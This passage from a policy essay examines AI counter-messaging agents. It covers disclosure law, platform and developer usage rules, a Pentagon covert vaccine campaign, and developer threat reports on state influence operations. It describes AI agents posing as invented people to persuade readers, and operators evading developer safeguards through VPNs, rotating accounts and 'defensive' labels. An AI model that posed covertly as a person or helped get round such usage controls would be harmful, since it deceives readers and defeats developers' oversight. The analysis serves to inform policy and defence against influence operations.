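Much of the harm fell on people who had no part in the decision. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. Covert rebuttals could do the same damage in any thread where readers later discover them.

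The Zurich case is strong evidence against agents posing as invented people. It is much weaker evidence against uninvited replies from an agent that identifies itself, because researchers normally need informed consent from the people they experiment on, while a charity doesn't need readers' consent to post a correction.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the broadest current rules. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 but left most of Article 50 on schedule. The only delay to Article 50 gave older systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate, and that deadline has passed.

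Articles 50(1) and 50(4) matter most for a rebuttal bot. Article 50(1) requires the provider of a system that interacts directly with people to make sure they know it's an AI, which protects the person the bot answers. Article 50(4) requires anyone who uses AI to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it, which also protects bystanders.

In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission lists bots on social networks among the systems that Article 50(1) covers. It adds that AI agents must disclose the person on whose behalf they act, so Ballot Facts would have to name the re-election campaign. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Article 50 itself doesn't require operators to disclose that accounts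 are coordinated or what they are trying to achieve.

An organisation that builds its own agent and runs it under its own name counts as a provider, even if it's a public authority. Its disclosure must be clear by the first interaction, and a hidden watermark or a line in the terms of use isn't enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

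Under the main exemption for published text, a deployer can leave out the AI label if a person with relevant knowledge has checked the substance, including the facts, and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. A spell-check or a review by a second AI isn't enough. Article 50(1) also doesn't apply when people properly review the AI's replies and send them as their own. An election office could therefore use AI to draft its corrections and publish them without an AI label if its staff checked their substance.

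Other exemptions leave more room for undisclosed AI use. Article 50 exempts systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, and the Commission's examples include an AI undercover agent. Private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label the text they publish, though the system's provider still has duties. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so an experiment like Zurich's might not breach Article 50, although research ethics standards would still apply. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are also outside the Act, which could exempt some covert state campaigns.

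California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity only when the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Disclosing that the account is a bot is a complete defence.

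The false gardener probably meets all these conditions if its operator is trying to influence an election. A rebuttal bot that posed as another gardener but gave the correct count probably wouldn't, because its operator isn't deceiving anyone about the content. Schwartz (2019) likewise concluded that the law would leave public-service bots largely unaffected. A bill to broaden the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025. According to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026), large businesses in California will have to disclose their AI chatbots from 2027. That rule seems unlikely to reach most charities or election offices.

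Most newer state laws cover chatbots that talk privately with customers or act as companions. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with companion laws, three of them in force by September 2026. DLA Piper (2026) found that nearly all the state disclosure laws it reviewed, including Maine's, appear to apply only to one-to-one exchanges with consumers. Tennessee has banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since July 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). One of the Zurich personas, the trauma counsellor, comes close to what Tennessee bans.

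Several states also have rules for political advertising. California requires political committees to add a disclaimer to advertisements that AI has generated or substantially altered, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Two federal labelling bills from 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, did not become law.

| Rule | Who must disclose | Main limits | Does it cover a rebuttal bot? |
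|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of interactive AI, and deployers that publish AI text on public matters | Exempts properly reviewed text and some police, personal and research uses | Yes, unless people properly review the replies |
| California's bot law | People who use bots to deceive others about sales or votes | Requires intent to deceive about the content | Rarely, if the rebuttal is accurate |
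| Maine's bot law | People who use bots in trade or commerce with consumers | Applies only where consumers may think the bot is human | No, unless it's doing business |
| State companion laws | Providers of companion chatbots | Details vary by state | Very unlikely |
| California's political advertising rule | Political committees | Applies only to advertisements | Possibly, if a committee's reply counts as an advertisement |

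An accurate rebuttal bot that hides its operator may therefore be illegal in Paris and legal in Los Angeles.

### What the platforms require

Platforms' own rules can cover accounts that these laws miss. The moderators of r/changemyview argued that the Zurich accounts broke both Reddit's ban on misleading impersonation and the forum's rules on AI. But Reddit asks for proof that a person runs an account only when it suspects a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). A well-written persona can avoid suspicion for months, as the Zurich accounts did.

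In 2020, Twitter (now X) told developers to state in a bot's profile that the account was a bot and who was behind it. That would cover two of the four disclosures.

Facebook's rules against deceptive networks made no exception for a defensive aim. In December 2020, the company removed both the French and the Russian accounts that had been fighting each other in the Central African Republic. Any defender that uses fake personas risks having its accounts removed, even where no law forbids them.

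### The case for hiding the source

The best argument for covert counter-messaging is that disclosure can endanger the person running the agent or lead readers to dismiss accurate information. A dissident who runs an agent to correct state propaganda could go to prison if identified. Someone who thinks the election office is corrupt may ignore its figures but accept the same figures from a neighbour. If every accurate reply has to carry an official name, the replies may mainly help people who already trust officials, while the opposing campaign can still pose as large numbers of neighbours.

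One view is that a covert correction does readers no harm if it is true. A commenter on Retraction Watch similarly defended the Zurich accounts, arguing that the words changed people's minds and that everyone on the forum used a pseudonym anyway.

The difficulty with this defence is that a deployer gains little by hiding the source unless readers would care about it, and in that case the deployer is withholding something they would use to judge the message. A defender could answer that some readers judge badly, for example by rejecting a correct ballot count because an official published it. But the deployer can address that distrust openly by asking a group those readers trust, such as a local veterans' association, to check the count and publish it under its own name.

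The risk of exposure also makes covert messaging a poor choice. Suppose a labelled agent moves readers by 9 points and an agent posing as a human moves them by 10, roughly the difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. If readers who discover the deception return to their original opinions, the covert agent does better only when the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. If it moved readers by 12 points, the threshold would be 25 percent. Including any loss of trust in honest accounts would lower both thresholds.

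Covert accounts can also endanger the people they are meant to help. Once a government has exposed one foreign network of accounts posing as its citizens, it can more easily dismiss real critics as bots. Dissidents who write their own posts then have to prove they are real people, which they may not be able to do safely.

Secrecy may still be justified in rare cases. Another commenter on the Retraction Watch article borrowed a test from the ethicist Sissela Bok, in which the public judges a secret practice in general without seeing the details. A government can't publish its war plans, for example, but it can ask the public whether secret war plans are acceptable. Undercover policing can pass a test like this where a law states its purposes and limits. A defender who wants to run accounts posing as invented citizens should be willing to ask the public to approve the practice, even if each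 account has to stay secret. Defenders who expect the public to refuse don't have a good case for going ahead.

### Anonymous people and labelled machines

A dissident can keep their name secret and still label their agent. The account could carry the notice "Automated. Run by people who can't safely give their names. One of three accounts. We post court records that state media omit." Readers would then know that a machine is writing, how many accounts there are and what they are for. They could also trust the account less because its operators withhold their names.

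EU law may not allow this arrangement. The European Commission wants agents to disclose whom they act for, and neither of the two exceptions to Article 50(1) covers people in danger. An exile in Berlin who built such an agent could therefore have to choose between breaking the rule and putting relatives at home at risk.

A trusted intermediary could check who runs an agent while keeping the operator's name private. The Commission suggests that digital identity wallets could hold verified statements about an agent's identity, attributes and authorisations. A press freedom organisation could adapt this idea by publicly confirming that no government runs the agent. It would have to keep as little information as possible and protect its records from hackers and courts.

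In some countries, labeling an account as a machine would be enough to get it blocked. People there can still draft posts with AI's help, then read each one themselves and publish it under a pseudonym. This is much slower than running an agent, but a real person decides to make each statement.

Enforcing bot labels could threaten people's anonymity if platforms asked everyone for identity documents. Reddit's policy of checking only suspicious accounts is easier on people who need anonymity, though it misses many bots. A check only needs to show that a person controls the account, not who that person is. US law protects some anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

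Unlike an anonymous leaflet writer, who still speaks as one person, the operator of Ballot Facts appears as forty separate services. Platforms could give each operator a public pseudonym and show it on all of that operator's automated accounts, so that readers could see which accounts belong together without learning anyone's name. A pseudonym wouldn't be enough for the re-election campaign behind Ballot Facts, because voters need to know when a candidate is paying for the answers.

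## Who may legitimately run a counter-messaging agent?

Almost anyone can legitimately answer a false claim in public under their own name, with or without an AI agent. Legitimacy is harder to judge when the deployer has power over the people it answers, as governments and platforms do, or posts so much that it crowds everyone else out. Even if a label identifies such a deployer to readers, it may still be wrong for that deployer to post at all.

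The usual defence of counter-messaging is that the remedy for bad speech is more speech, a principle Justice Louis Brandeis stated in a 1927 Supreme Court opinion. The National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California* explains that California had convicted Anita Whitney, who helped to organise a branch of the Communist Party, under a law against joining groups that advocated political change through crime or violence. The Court upheld the conviction. Brandeis accepted that result but argued for much stronger protection of speech, writing that if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence." The Free Speech Center notes that this idea became known as the counterspeech doctrine, and that a majority of the Court accepted Brandeis's position on free speech in 1931.

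Brandeis was explaining why governments shouldn't punish speech, not claiming that every way of answering it is acceptable. His argument also depends on conditions that AI changes. He named two: time to answer and listeners who can reason about what they hear. A third, unstated condition is that both sides can get a hearing.

An AI agent can write an answer in seconds, but someone still has to establish the facts, because AI tools can repeat false claims, as they did with the accusation against James Talarico. Automation therefore saves a defender time only when someone has already checked the claim.

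The COVID-19 debates that Rahman and colleagues ran suggest that Brandeis's confidence in listeners is reasonable if they hear both sides. But on social media, most people who see a claim never see the reply.

Equal access is harder to achieve, because two evenly matched campaigns can leave little room for anyone else. In the contest model, they crowded out most of what ordinary people wrote. Brandeis called public discussion a political duty and considered "an inert people" the greatest menace to freedom. A debate between two programs that leaves the residents out would fail by that standard, even if the honest program won.

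### When more speech silences people

The legal scholar Tim Wu argued in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017) that American free speech law developed when there were few speakers and plenty of attention. Attention is now scarce, so a government can silence critics by burying what they say, a tactic Wu calls flooding or "reverse censorship". The Chinese government's distracting posts are one example. In another, someone used bots to send US regulators comments against net neutrality rules under more than 100,000 stolen identities.

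Wu also points to the First World War, when the US government prosecuted critics and ran a propaganda agency with over 150,000 employees. Judges eventually limited the prosecutions, but they never examined the propaganda, which Wu thinks probably had more influence on wartime speech. American law still places few limits on what the government itself says. A county that posted 9,000 messages about ballot tracking could drown out residents' complaints without censoring anyone, and a court might allow it.

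Geoffrey Stone, a law professor at the University of Chicago, replied to Wu in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Stone argues that flooding matters so much only because the courts have been so successful at stopping the government from imprisoning its critics. Letting officials punish falsehoods would put that success at risk, since they would probably prosecute only the falsehoods that hurt them. He thinks most of the response has to come from the people themselves, who can cope with distortions once someone points them out.

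Stone's warning about selective prosecution also applies to rebuttals. An election office has a stronger motive to correct a rumour that it lost ballots than a mistaken report that it counted them in record time. The last step of the reply is weak because flooding works by keeping things from people's attention.

### Whose interests are at stake?

The case for permitting a counter-messaging agent can rest entirely on people's interests, without assuming that an AI has a right to speak. Police who confiscate a megaphone may violate the rights of the person using it and stop a crowd from hearing a speech, even though the megaphone itself has no rights.

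The deployer has an interest in speaking, but this doesn't include a right to appear as many different people. The interest is strongest when a person has chosen the message, and it weakens as the agent decides more for itself.

Listeners have an interest in hearing an answer, whoever gives it. This matters most for agents run by governments. An election office, for example, has no opinions of its own that need protecting, so its best reason to reply is that voters need to know how many ballots it rejected and why.

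Ordinary participants have an interest in being heard and in getting replies from other people, but researchers have paid this less attention. *AI and Deliberation*, a review of 171 articles about AI in online discussions, found that most of the work tried to make discussion more rational or civil, and little of it tried to make discussion more equal or reciprocal. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* warns that synthetic persuasion could overpower traditional civil society.

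These interests conflict less than they might seem to. The first accurate reply to the false gardener helps the deployer and the bystanders and does almost no harm to other participants. By the fiftieth, another reply in the same thread gives bystanders no new information and pushes residents' comments further down the page. Limiting the number of replies therefore protects participants without taking much from anyone else.

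### Does a person have to stand behind the answer?

A deeper objection is that counterspeech is valuable because a person chose to speak. Tech Policy Press' *Can AI Rescue Democracy?* argues that AI can't do what democratic life most needs, which is to engage and debate with other people, including those whose ideas we abhor. Blasi (2000), in *Brandeis and the First Amendment*, similarly reads Brandeis as treating the choice between repression and toleration as a test of character. A resident who contradicts the neighbours about the ballots may lose friends over it, but an agent risks nothing, so its reply isn't evidence that anyone cares enough to object.

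Several researchers address this question in *The Role of AI for Counter Speech* (2026), a special issue of *Media and Communication* that Frischlich, Buerger and Obermaier are editing. In *Threat and Remedy* (2026), Rieger and Haim distinguish AI that helps people write counterspeech, AI that posts it independently, and AI that guides a conversation between people who disagree. They consider the first the most promising because a person remains responsible for the message.

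One such tool, CounterQuill, teaches users about counterspeech, helps them brainstorm, and then writes a reply with them. Its users felt more confident, felt more strongly that the reply was theirs, and were more willing to post it than people who used a general chatbot. In other research that Rieger and Haim describe, people welcomed AI as a source of information, training and emotional support, but worried about authenticity when it spoke for them. AI can also help after someone posts, for example by dealing with hostile replies.

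Rieger and Haim also cite experiments with 809 people in which AI-generated counterspeech could make readers more willing to engage, though less so when they knew it came from an AI. If readers join in partly because they think another person already has, fewer of them will do so when the agent is labelled as an AI.

The objection is convincing for messages whose meaning depends on the sender. A refugee who sees forty strangers condemn an abusive post learns that forty people are on their side, which they could not learn from forty automated condemnations. The objection is much less convincing for a ballot count, which is useful if it is correct and someone is accountable for errors. Deployers could therefore use agents for facts and leave solidarity, condemnation and political opinion to people, who may want an AI's help with the writing.

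### Comparing the deployers

Kinds of deployers differ in why they would reply and how they could misuse an agent. The last column below lists suggestions for what each could reasonably do.

| Deployer | Best reason to let it reply | Main danger | Reasonable scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government office | Holds records that the public needs | Can use public money and authority against critics | Facts from its own records |
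| Political party | Voters expect to hear its side | Has a motive to call its opponents manipulators | Claims about its own candidates and policies |
| Platform | Can see signs of coordination and place a correction beside a post | Also controls ranking and suspensions | Corrections under published rules that outsiders can audit |
| Civic group | Can be independent of parties and the state | Donors may influence what it corrects | Subjects it knows well, with its donors named |
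| Individual | Has the same freedom to reply as anyone else | Can now post as much as an organisation | One account that posts at a modest rate |

A party's bias does little harm if the party's name is on the agent. The danger grows when the party wins office and can pay for the agent with public money. Stone thinks a state government would surely violate the Constitution if it used public funds to support only Republican candidates. A "fact-checking" agent run by a governor's office during a campaign could have much the same effect while looking like a public service. Schroeder and colleagues observe that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information. They want safeguards against manipulation to cover parties, campaigns and officeholders, along with their contractors and linked media.

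*Chatmods, Counterspeech & Disinformation Disruption* (Wihbey, 2024) discusses platforms' use of "chatmods", AI agents that would talk to users about problematic behaviour instead of removing their posts. In a survey in the United States, Britain and Canada, about half of respondents accepted a chatbot starting a conversation with an abusive user. More than 85 percent worried that it would misunderstand words or context, and roughly 60 percent that it might create divisions. This is weak support, and because the question was about abuse, it doesn't show that people would accept a platform's agent correcting their politics. Wihbey asks whether such an agent should sound like a police officer, a referee or a gentle inquirer. Whatever its tone, users will know that the platform can suspend them. X's own note writer avoids part of this problem because volunteers decide whether its notes appear.

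Civic groups lack the power of a platform or a government, but not everyone will see them as neutral. Wardle and colleagues point out that the same AI message can strike one reader as expertise and another as a company's script. A veterans' association, a church network and a civil liberties group, each running a modest agent, might therefore reach more people than one national fact-checking agent would.

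The case for allowing individuals is the simplest, since someone who runs one labelled bot does little more than a keen commenter. But a person with 1,000 accounts has the reach of an organisation and should meet the same standards. Platforms would do better to base their rules on how much a deployer posts than on whether it is a company, a charity or a person.

### What governments have done

The US military's covert campaign against a Chinese vaccine shows how a response to real disinformation can become something worse. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) traces the campaign to the spring of 2020. Chinese officials had claimed without evidence that an American service member might have brought COVID-19 to Wuhan, and Chinese intelligence operatives had spread a related story through fake accounts. American commanders wanted to respond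 and to counter the influence China was gaining by sending masks and vaccines abroad.

Reuters found at least 300 of the military's accounts on X posing as Filipinos and calling Chinese masks and vaccines fake. Posts aimed at Muslim countries warned that China's vaccines might contain pork gelatin. A senior officer told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." The main target, Sinovac's vaccine, was less effective than the leading American ones, but the World Health Organization approved it, and it was the main vaccine available in the Philippines for about a year.

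At least six senior American diplomats objected, but a secret order from 2019 allowed commanders to proceed without their consent. Facebook executives, who had easily identified the accounts, warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 and the White House in early 2021. By that spring, the National Security Council had ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages, though some deceptive posts continued into the summer. Reuters couldn't establish how many people saw the campaign or whether it caused deaths. In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, but Filipinos already had other reasons to distrust vaccines, including an earlier controversy over a dengue vaccine.

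The Pentagon later required commanders to work closely with diplomats and restricted messaging aimed at broad populations. These changes may prevent another anti-vaccine campaign, but they do not end the use of false identities. The Pentagon's audit criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from, and in February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

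People ran that campaign, but the military has since looked for ways to automate such work. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) describes a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The list included systems of AI agents "to increase the scale of influence operations", and the command's document mentioned suppressing "dissenting arguments" among foreign audiences. A spokesperson said that people would oversee any such system and that the command's operations don't target Americans. The document shows that the command wanted these systems but doesn't show that it has built any. If it does build one, it will struggle to keep the messages abroad, because posts written for foreign audiences can easily reach Americans.

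The State Department took a more open approach through its Global Engagement Center, a since-closed office that worked against foreign propaganda. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) describes a dispute over the center's record. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary for public diplomacy, accused it of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta has a stake in the argument, having helped run the research partnership that received the center's reports. By DiResta's count, the center sent 15 relevant tips, the researchers considered nine worth raising with a platform, and none was a request to remove anyone's speech.

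In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, and Rogers welcomed the takedown as a shift towards "counterspeech and exposure". Exposing a network gives the public information, but suspending its accounts is removal, not counterspeech. Officials who ask for authority to run counterspeech should therefore specify what they plan to do.

A government has little excuse for hiding that it is the speaker. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, argues in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that private speakers may often have a right to anonymity, but that there is little reason to let a government pretend to be someone else. Even if the government invents a speaker rather than impersonating a real person, it still misleads the audience.

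### Conditions for a defensive agent

Schroeder and colleagues say defensive agents may be the most dangerous countermeasure they discuss, because a government could use them to suppress dissent or help incumbents. They would consider such agents only under strict, transparent and democratically accountable rules. The table lists their conditions and shows how they apply to the vaccine campaign.

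| Condition | What it requires | The vaccine campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight | Someone outside the operation can review it | Commanders overrode the diplomats who objected |
| Public criteria | Anyone can check what counts as a manipulative campaign | The programme was secret |
| Clear marking | Every message carries a watermark and names its source | Accounts posed as local people |
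| Verified manipulation | Agents act only after someone has detected and confirmed a campaign | China's false claims were real, but the posts attacked a vaccine |
| Precision over volume | Agents answer selectively and don't flood a platform | Hundreds of accounts spread messages across several regions |

The comparison suggests adding an explicit rule that each reply must be accurate and must address the campaign's claims. Schroeder and colleagues expect defensive agents to spread accurate information, but they don't list accuracy among their requirements for governing those agents. Because a real Chinese campaign came first, a commander could have claimed to be answering verified manipulation while spreading fear about a vaccine.

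Verification should also cover whether a campaign is reaching anyone. DiResta recalls six foreign networks that targeted the 2022 midterms and posted 705,864 tweets, about 84 percent of which got no likes. Although these campaigns were real, most of their messages needed no answer.

The conditions can also conflict. Schroeder and colleagues want agents to act only on verified manipulation, but suggest warning communities before a campaign takes hold. Both are possible if investigators confirm a campaign while it is still small.

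Rieger and Haim propose a graduated approach, in which all AI-assisted counterspeech discloses its AI authorship and treats social groups equally, and institutions that can manage it also meet stricter requirements for public participation. This is practical, since a small charity could hardly set up an oversight board for one reply bot. But the stricter rules should depend on a deployer's power as well as its capacity, so a government that says it lacks the staff for independent oversight shouldn't be running the agent.

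### Who would apply the conditions?

The deployer can't be the only judge of whether it has met these conditions. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, nongovernmental organisations and multilateral institutions that would publish verified reports on influence campaigns. In a companion essay, *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst insist that it must not become a government "Ministry of Truth". The observatory would establish whether an apparent crowd was a coordinated swarm and leave others to judge who was right.

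The Stanford Internet Observatory is a precedent for this kind of work. Between 2019 and 2024, it published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and account takedowns, according to DiResta, who worked there. Platforms could see login patterns and device information, while the observatory's researchers could follow a campaign across platforms. Their evidence sometimes supported a platform's conclusions and sometimes didn't. They also investigated covert operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon, which is a good sign of independence. But critics portrayed such research as censorship, so a new observatory would need money and legal protection that no single government could withdraw.

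An observatory could find that accounts are coordinated, but that wouldn't show that their claims are false. The observatory also couldn't order a government to switch off an agent. One workable arrangement would be for the observatory to confirm that a campaign is coordinated, a separate body to write the replies, and a court or ombudsman to hear complaints and stop the agent if necessary.

### When real activists look like a swarm

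Suppose 300 parents learn that the county rejected 212 ballots and ask for an audit. They agree on a message in a group chat and post it within the same hour, and some use AI to translate it or improve the wording. Like the nurses posting before a strike vote, they could easily be mistaken for a swarm. Yet Schroeder and colleagues accept that openly used AI tools could help people who lack time or fluency in the language to take part. If the county's agent tells readers that the messages come from a manipulation campaign, the county will have used its public authority to discredit its critics.

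Even a fairly accurate detector would make this mistake often, because genuine groups probably far outnumber swarms. Suppose investigators examine 1,000 groups of coordinated accounts, of which 20 are swarms. If their software catches 90 percent of the swarms and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine groups, it will flag 18 swarms and 49 groups of real people. Almost three-quarters of the flagged groups would be genuine. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 16 swarms and two or three genuine groups flagged, but only if it used different evidence and its errors were independent of the first check's.

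Opponents can also keep calling the parents bots after a false accusation has been corrected. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may make such accusations deliberately to discredit someone. The researchers want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to have a process for dealing with false positives. The anonymous credentials that Marcus and colleagues describe could help the parents clear themselves on appeal without giving their names to the office they are criticising.

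The county can avoid most of the danger if its agent answers only the claim and explains how to request an audit. If an observatory later reports that the accounts belong to a swarm, it should publish its evidence and give the account holders a chance to respond before any defensive agent repeats the finding. If the finding turns out to be wrong, any agent that repeated it should post the retraction in every thread where it did so.

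## Should model developers permit or refuse counter-messaging?

Model developers should permit counter-messaging that is open about its source, and refuse to help with fake identities even when the customer calls the purpose defensive. A developer trains a model and sets the terms for its use, so an election office could meet every condition for running an agent legitimately and still lose the agent if the developer suspended the office's account. Anthropic's current rules come close to the position recommended here. OpenAI's are stricter because they also bar openly partisan messages at scale.

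### What the rules cover

A new version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, and a new version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on November 20. Neither mentions counter-messaging, so what a defender may do depends on rules written mainly with attackers in mind.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | Bans scaled messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure | Doesn't ban it unless it is false, misleading or deceptive about its source |
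| Impersonation | Bans it | Bans it, along with invented personas that mislead people about who is speaking |
| Coordinated accounts | Bans fake comments and other posts that imitate public support | Bans networks that hide a common source |
| Automated posting | Bans it for campaign messages, and bans spam | Doesn't ban it if readers know it is automated, but bans spam and fake engagement |
| Counter-messaging | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

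OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* applies the ban on campaigning to every user, not only official campaigns, and to implied support as well as open endorsement. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to produce posts and comments at scale, run a public chatbot or write messages for particular groups of voters, even if a person reviews each message. OpenAI says the ban is meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

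A reply that gives the county's count of rejected ballots doesn't support any candidate, so this ban shouldn't affect it. Corrections about candidates are harder to classify. An agent that told thousands of Texans the video about James Talarico was false would correct a lie but also help Talarico two weeks before an election. OpenAI's examples don't make clear whether that counts as implied support.

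Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) was stricter and barred advocacy for any candidate, party, issue or position. Anthropic (2025) narrowed the ban because it was limiting legitimate uses. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 2026 policy loosens the rules further by dropping a ban on targeting voters with personalised messages and no longer listing automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use that needs human review. The change on targeting may matter less than it sounds, since personal information added less than half a point to persuasion in the large British experiments.

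The remaining rules mostly concern deception. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company already banned fake accounts and fabricated news sites, but in rules scattered across several sections. The new section bans fake personas, hidden sponsorship and networks of supposedly independent outlets. A separate rule requires AI agents that communicate directly with the public to disclose that they are AI. Ballot Facts, the hypothetical service with forty accounts and a secret political sponsor, would break several of these rules even if every figure it posted were correct.

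An honest defender could break some of the rules unintentionally. Anthropic bans tracking a person's online activity without consent, so an agent that followed particular accounts and waited for their next false claim might break the policy. An agent that searched for the claim itself would be less likely to. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also bans reporting posts or accounts in bulk, which a defender might otherwise try as a quicker alternative to replying.

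A separate OpenAI document, the *Model Spec* (2025), describes how the company's models should behave. It commits OpenAI not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. Posting ten thousand copies of an accurate ballot count would be scaled, but it would be odd to call it manipulation. The *Model Spec* also ranks instructions by authority, and neither a business nor a user can override the rules at the top. A deployer therefore can't get around those rules just by telling the model that an operation is defensive.

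### Where a developer can act

A developer can train its model to refuse certain requests, set terms that customers must accept, block particular outputs, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and publish what it finds. These measures rely on different information.

A model can refuse immediately, but it usually has only the current conversation to judge by. A request for 50 short posts praising a government minister could come from a novelist, a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda, or a campaign. Similarly, the *Model Spec* acknowledges that when a business connects its own software to an OpenAI model, the model can't tell whether there is a separate end user, or how its output relates to what that person sees.

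Developers can learn more from an account's activity over time than from one conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September threat report, describes a Kenyan operator who repeatedly asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous public comment. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, and the operator used the same method to promote shops. Anthropic found the account after a tip from OpenAI, which had seen related activity on its own service.

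Account monitoring can also hurt defenders. Rijo points out that Anthropic's policy used to say the company might act if it learned of a violation, and now says it might act if it suspects one. The new policy also adds milder penalties, including a warning. An agent that answers propaganda all day will process a lot of it and post at odd hours, much like the campaign it is answering. Mistakenly suspending an election office's agent in the last week before an election could do more damage than a refusal in September, when the office would still have time to find another model. Developers could reduce this risk by letting election offices and fact-checkers register their agents in advance.

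Experts have disagreed about how much to rely on terms and monitoring rather than on tests before release. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI for giving persuasion a smaller place in its safety framework. Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organisation that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it was reasonable to handle the risk through terms of service, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Later experiments with expert debaters show that researchers can measure how persuasive a model is. Such experiments can't show in advance who will use the model or for what, which terms and monitoring address.

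Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published standards, with a model from the same company usually acting as judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's standards 84 percent of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models have replaced both.

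### A state campaign seen from the inside

Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They came from governments, state media, marketing firms, party supporters and an exiled opposition movement. A developer may see such an operation while the operators are still choosing targets and writing plans, earlier than a social media platform, which usually sees it once the posts are circulating.

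Three of the accounts belonged to people working in or for Iranian state propaganda institutions. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so they used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. But they identified themselves by naming their employers, jobs and cities in conversation, and some of the documents they prepared had official footers.

The operators used Claude to write manuals, list foreign officials and opposition figures to target, describe personas, and draw up posting schedules. They also used it to turn Iranian intelligence bulletins into content in six languages, some of it written to look like the work of foreign or independent authors. During the war with the United States and Israel, they attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND and Brookings. Readers would have had little reason to connect the posts with a ministry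 in Tehran.

A developer has the opposite weakness, because it largely loses sight of the text once the operators copy it out of the chatbot. Anthropic relied on other companies, journalists and public sources to find out what happened next. Most of the content it traced drew little or no response from real people. The highest grade it gave on the six-point Breakout Scale was a 4, for a Russian operation in the Central African Republic whose material aired daily on a local radio station. That fits OpenAI's finding that campaigns reach further through established media than through fake accounts.

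The report may make enforcement look more effective than it is. Anthropic selected the cases, and it can't see operations that use other models. It says it stopped a French advertising agency's network early, before the network built a real audience, but by then the network had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. In Bangladesh, one person had rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented news for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that had lost power. Banning accounts clearly slows such people down, but it may take a while to stop them.

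### Why a campaign may call itself defensive

One of the nine operations was presented as a defence against disinformation. Anthropic traced it to a technology company in Istanbul, which had used Claude to build a system for influencing politics in Malaysia. The system ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site, and profiled voters by race, religion and attitudes to royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It also produced dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

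The defensive label had an obvious commercial use because the company was seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator. A regulator could openly buy a counter-disinformation tool, which it could hardly do with a thousand fake citizens. The label might also make a model or a developer's staff less likely to flag the work.

Some operators may believe their work is defensive. The Iranian accounts described theirs as part of a "soft war" and tied it to "explanatory jihad", an official doctrine that makes producing propaganda a religious and strategic duty. Someone who thinks foreign powers are lying about Iran could see that duty as correcting falsehoods. The plans included early warning procedures, as a real defence might, but also "counter-narrative" material against the Bahá'í, a religious minority that Iran persecutes.

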